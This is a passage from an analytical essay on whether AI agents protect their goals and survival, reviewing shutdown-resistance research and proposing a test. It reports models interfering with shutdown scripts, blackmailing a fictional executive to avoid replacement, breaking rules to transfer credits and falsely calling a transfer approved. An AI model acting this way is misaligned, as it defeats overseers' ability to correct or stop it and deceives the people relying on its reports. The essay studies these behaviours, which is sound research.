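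The critic answers that someone is irrational for neglecting the necessary means to a goal, not for failing to achieve it. A careful painter fails if the house burns down overnight, but she has done nothing wrong.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. When she leaves the button alone, she intends the wall to be blue, believes that it will be blue only if she intends to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. Those are the three conditions for incoherence, and none of them depends on what she will want tomorrow. But if she gives up on the wall on the first morning, she may never have met all three conditions at once, and giving up an end doesn't violate means-end coherence. So Southan and colleagues seem to be right about an agent that drops its goal outright, but wrong about one that still has its goal and knowingly lets it lapse later. The second case is closer to the one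 Bostrom describes, in which an agent sees an alteration coming and can prevent it.

Even then, means-end coherence requires an agent to protect its goal only if the agent believes that doing so is necessary for achieving it. If Marian can pay a decorator today to finish the wall tomorrow, she can let the goal lapse and still get her blue wall.

### Which goal judges the future

Other commenters approached the problem through expected utility. Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day for ten days and succeeds nine times in ten. After the first day, a technician offers to replace its goal with that of staying in the depot, which it would achieve every day without fail. Whether it should accept depends on which goal it uses to judge the later days:

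| What the robot counts over ten days | Keeps its goal | Accepts the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 9 | 0.9 |
| Days on which it achieves whatever goal it has that day | 9 | 9.9 |

One commenter expressed the difference in formulas. An agent of the first kind maximizes E[Σ V₀(*s*ₜ)], where V₀ is its present utility function and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at each later time *t*. An agent of the second kind maximizes E[Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ)], where Vₜ is the utility function it has at time *t*. The first agent refuses the offer, while the second accepts it and would like its goals to be as easy as possible to achieve.

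*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes an agent of the first kind and says it will never choose an action that alters its utility function, provided that it cares only about maximizing that function and is intelligent enough to predict the alteration. "Never" is too strong, given Bostrom's exceptions, but the second condition matters. A robot that doesn't know that tonight's software update will replace its goal has no reason to refuse the update, however much it cares about parcels. To protect a goal for its own sake, an agent has to represent the goal as something that could change and foresee what would happen if it did. The habit robot can do neither. It might still learn to avoid technicians if it had missed rewards after their visits, but it wouldn't be avoiding them to keep its goal.

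Southan says his argument assumes neither kind of agent. He suggests that an agent might judge the future by its present goal, but take into account that it won't have that goal later, and conclude that failing at it then is irrelevant. His example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. A commenter counted this as one failure, judged by the goal she had on Monday. Southan counts none, because she no longer had that goal when she declined.

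Some goals matter to an agent only for as long as it has them. A man who books a table for Friday because he expects to be hungry loses nothing that matters to him if he has no appetite on Friday. But a woman who leaves her house to a hospital wants the hospital to have it after her death, when she will no longer want anything. If a machine wants paperclips to exist whether or not it goes on wanting them, its present goal counts against any change that would lead to fewer of them.

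The dispute is therefore partly about what a goal is. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. One commenter objected that a goal with none of the effects of a desire is hardly a goal, and that someone who tells his boss his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. Another thought people will probably build machines that judge the future by their present values, since humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a prediction about the machines people are likely to build, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a thesis that would also hold for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

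### Survival and resources

Southan and colleagues raise the timing problem only for goal preservation. It doesn't apply to acquiring resources, because an agent that gives away its resources usually still has its goal afterwards and is then less able to achieve it, like Marian without her paint.

It is less clear whether an agent must protect its own survival. A dead agent has no goals, so an agent that lets itself be destroyed never fails at a goal it still has. Broome's hotel guest on the window sill fails to live only once he is dead, and by then he doesn't intend anything. If Southan and colleagues' reason for excusing Marian were good enough, it would excuse him too, although philosophers use him as a standard example of instrumental irrationality. Southan and colleagues can reply that the means he neglects is jumping, whereas their exception covers only the means of keeping a goal.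 But then they need a further reason to treat the means of keeping a goal differently from other means.

The argument also indirectly affects the other subgoals. If surviving or acquiring resources becomes very difficult over the years, an agent that can drop its goal without being irrational may do that instead. Predictions about such an agent therefore need a reason to think it will keep its goal. The reason needn't be Bostrom's. If its designers have made its goal impossible to change, the agent may never do anything to protect the goal, but a charged battery will still be just as useful to it.

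## What AI agents do when threatened with shutdown

Since 2025, several research groups have put working AI agents in situations where someone is about to switch them off. These agents are language models, neural networks that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. Further training rewards them for following instructions and finishing tasks, and a surrounding program lets them read files and run commands. Some of them have interfered with the shutdown. There are at least four explanations:

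- *Task reasoning.* The agent represents staying on as a means to completing its task.
- *Finishing habit.* Training has left the agent with a tendency to carry on until a task is done, much as it left the habit robot with a tendency to charge.
- *Imitation.* Human writing is full of characters, including machines, that fight for their lives, and the agent produces more of the same.
- *Misread instruction.* The agent thinks the task has priority over the shutdown, or that the shutdown notice is a puzzle it has to solve.

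Only task reasoning requires the agent to connect survival with its goal.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent research group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would start a script to shut them down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown and kept answering problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user's message also included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

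*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports a much higher figure, about 90 percent, for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions. Palisade sometimes put its instructions in the user's message and sometimes in the developer's standing instructions, which may explain the difference.

A model that shut down would leave problems unsolved, so as far as it could tell, it had to stay on to complete the task. Task reasoning therefore predicts that the model would resist shutdown here, but so do the other three explanations.

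Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to separate some of them in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). In their version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would make it fail. They ran each condition 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
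| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No priority instruction, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to submit early or save work. Gemini therefore didn't necessarily sabotage the 93 percent of runs outside the 7 percent in which it complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with about 500 runs per condition.

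Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive does. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

The results are evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake, because a model with that wish should have shown it when the researchers threatened to wipe it. They are much weaker evidence against the view that the model resists shutdown because it reasons that its task requires it to stay on. When the instructions give shutdown priority, the model still has to stay on to finish the maths, but complying matters more, so an agent that reasoned perfectly about means would give up the maths and comply. The last condition comes closer to testing this view, because the model no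 longer needs to stay on once it has submitted its answers. But by then it also has nothing left to finish and no conflicting instructions, so a model that had resisted out of a habit of finishing tasks, or because it misread its instructions, would be expected to comply too.

One commenter on the report distinguished *narrow* instrumental convergence, where a model sees that shutdown would stop it from doing its current task, from a *general* kind, where training has led it to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought instruction following and the narrow kind fully explained the results. Another replied that there was no real difference between the two kinds, since a model need only notice that the same reasoning applies to many tasks. But the general kind, as the first commenter described it, could be a habit that involves no reasoning about tasks.

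### Replacement by a model with the same goal

In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models. As Chin describes it, each model worked with a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

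The executive didn't exist, so no model could *know* that it had to blackmail him to stay in operation. Any model that blackmailed him for this reason was acting on a false belief, like the mistaken robot.

In some versions of the scenario, the company's plans conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. In others, the model faced only replacement. Survival looks necessary for the model's goal if a successor with a different goal would abandon its work, but not if the successor would carry on with the same goal, as with the robot whose parcel a courier will deliver. Yet some models resorted to blackmail when they faced only replacement. If they understood that the work would continue without them, they weren't treating survival as a necessary means to it. They might still have thought they would do the work better than the successor, which would make their survival a contributory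 means.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the models sometimes reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own interests. It concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns of behaviour that the scenario triggers.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace its current AI system with one that scores up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate to replace it. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in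 the second. Most models did this in over 40 percent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4.

If the goal is to have the company's work done well, these models were protecting a system that the goal didn't require. When playing the current system, they often cited switching costs that nobody had mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the candidate. More reasoning before answering reduced the bias. One Qwen model's bias fell from 76.6 percent to 33.2 percent in the version that reasons at length. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the bias comes from reasoning about the task, because one would expect such reasoning to grow stronger when a model has more time to think. A model that argues for whichever role it has been given would produce the same pattern without caring about its survival.

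### Learning to sound like a survivor

Imitation can produce this behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving, for example because shutdown would lose unfinished work. In 36 new conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, the trained models also argued for their own continuation, most strongly after training on answers rewritten to include such arguments. Examples can therefore teach a model to argue for its survival even if no task depends on its survival.

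According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AI had reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This doesn't prove that stories caused the blackmail in the first place, since the same training may have taught Claude to care more about other people.

Imitation is hardest to rule out when researchers score only what a model writes. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of this kind released by He and colleagues in 2025, contains 76 scenarios in six categories, including shutdown evasion, deception and self-replication. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reuses the benchmark and has another model judge the responses, counting a response as convergent if it proposes or endorses such a strategy. A response would count even if the model was only writing a plausible story about a threatened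 machine. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) accordingly calls the benchmark an "output-level probe".

### Newer models and ordinary tasks

The 2025 rates are a poor guide to some newer models. Chin reports that recent Claude models never or almost never blackmail in the original scenario, though Anthropic has found other worrying behaviour in different tests.

In the largest newer experiment, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents doing ordinary programming work and asked seven models to continue from there. The 63,000 tests came from two collections of benchmark tasks and one of real developers' conversations. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent of tests in the three collections. Qwen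 3.8 27B reached 11.7 percent in one collection, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent. Grok 4.6, a later relative of Palisade's most resistant model, never exceeded 0.4 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, because models in this experiment could only answer a request, not tamper with the shutdown mechanism.

Without the signature check, the rates were mostly higher. Qwen failed to stop in 47.5 percent of tests on one benchmark, and Fable 5 in 23 percent. Failing to stop may partly be sensible caution, since text that a model reads during a task can contain fake commands. When the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in the data, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

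One of the six requests said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. Models failed to stop least often after this request in all three collections. Task reasoning predicts this result, because staying on no longer serves a purpose, but so does a habit of finishing tasks, because there is nothing left to finish. In the developers' conversations, models failed to stop in only 0.4 percent of tests when a human overseer requested an emergency halt, compared with 0.3 percent after a cancellation. The task still needed finishing after the overseer's request, so the models seem to have responded to the request's wording or authority.

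Other details fit better with a habit of finishing tasks or a misreading of the instruction. On one benchmark, failures rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 percent near the end, where models also claimed more often that they were nearly finished. When told that it had used 95 percent of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

### When the shortcut is necessary

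In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied whether a questionable action was necessary. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which was against the rules in most conditions. The researchers tested each model on each task three times under each of eight conditions. They counted 86 shortcuts in 1,680 runs.

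In the baseline condition, the shortcut was useful but the official procedure also worked, and models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference overall, and adding a threat to their existence slightly lowered the rate. In another comparison, where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8 percent of runs when it was useful but in under 1 percent when it wasn't.

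This is the best evidence so far that what an action does for the task affects whether agents take it. It also shows that agents don't always take an action the task requires, since the models took no shortcut in more than four fifths of the blocked runs. For example, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits and left the job incomplete, whereas GLM-5.1 transferred credits from another team. GPT-5.5 may have wanted to complete the task just as much, but it also had the goal of obeying the rules.

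The result doesn't establish that the models represented the shortcut as *necessary*. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later audit confirmed as deliberate shortcuts, the model had tried the official procedure first. A simple learned rule, "if one tool fails, try another", would produce the same sequence. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn that whenever the official route was blocked, the model was given a way around the block, so the effect may be specific to these tasks. Most of the shortcuts also had nothing to do with survival.

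### What written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this may not be an accurate record of why they acted. In 78 of the 83 confirmed shortcuts, the model's ordinary prose connected the shortcut with the task. Some final messages were false, though. One Gemini model described a transfer as "finance-approved" when nobody had approved it.

The way researchers ask for reasoning can also shape it. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) prompts models to write both a "superficial thought" and an "inner thought", each ending in a choice, and a judge looks for self-preservation in either. But the inner thought is also written on request, and a model may fill it with what people expect a machine to hide.

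Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the reasons a model writes down affect its decision. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. They removed one sentence at a time, had the model rewrite everything after it 100 times, and repeated this if the same idea came back. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them hardly changed the models' decisions. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. They suggest that the remarks about survival were mostly rationalisations.

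This is good evidence against taking such remarks at face value, but it doesn't refute task reasoning. "My survival takes precedence" expresses a priority, whereas task reasoning needs something like "if they shut me down, the work will stop". A model could also rely on that connection without writing it down. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the hint, then pasted its opening sentences under the same question with the hint removed. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, which showed that the hint had influenced the reasoning throughout.

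Written reasoning is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. If a model writes that it must stay on because nobody else will finish the job, researchers can arrange for someone else to finish it and see what the model does.

### Changing only whether survival is needed

Suppose an agent has to convert 200 files. After it has converted 120, an automatic notice says that the machine will shut down in ten minutes to save money. The agent is able to change the shutdown schedule, but the rules forbid it. In one version of the scenario, the agent's handover document says that another agent will resume from the last saved file. In the other, it says that nobody will resume the job and that the system deletes incomplete results. Everything else stays the same, including the goal, the rules, the wording of the notice and the number of files left.

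The explanations make different predictions:

| If the agent interferes because of | Effect of saying that another agent will finish | What else should reduce interference |
|---|---|---|
| task reasoning | much less interference | giving the rules priority over the task |
| a finishing habit | little or no change | shutting down after the last file |
| imitation | little or no change | making the notice less like a scene from a story |
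| a misread instruction | little or no change | stating clearly which instruction comes first |

This experiment, like those that devalue a rat's food, changes a fact that should matter only to an agent that connects its action with the outcome.

Further versions could test the four views of what an agent needs to pursue a subgoal. If the agent interferes when the document falsely says that nobody will resume the job, belief without knowledge is enough. If the document says that the other agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, staying on is useful but not necessary. An agent that still interferes is acting on a credence, or at least behaving as if it had one. An agent that interferes only when nobody will finish the job may be responding to necessity, or may just think that a smaller gain isn't worth breaking a rule for.

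The experiment would need many runs because newer models seldom interfere with shutdown. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between interference rates of 1 and 2 percent at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version. This is affordable, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost about 300 dollars. However, if a model complied every time in both versions, the result would show only that it obeys the rules, not whether it recognizes how shutdown would affect the task.

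A positive result could still come from a more complex habit. If training included many handover notes, a model could have learned to stop whenever it sees one. Researchers should therefore make survival unnecessary for the goal in several unfamiliar ways. For instance, the document might say that the files will convert themselves when their owner next opens them. A model that had only learned a rule about handover notes would have no reason to stop after reading this.
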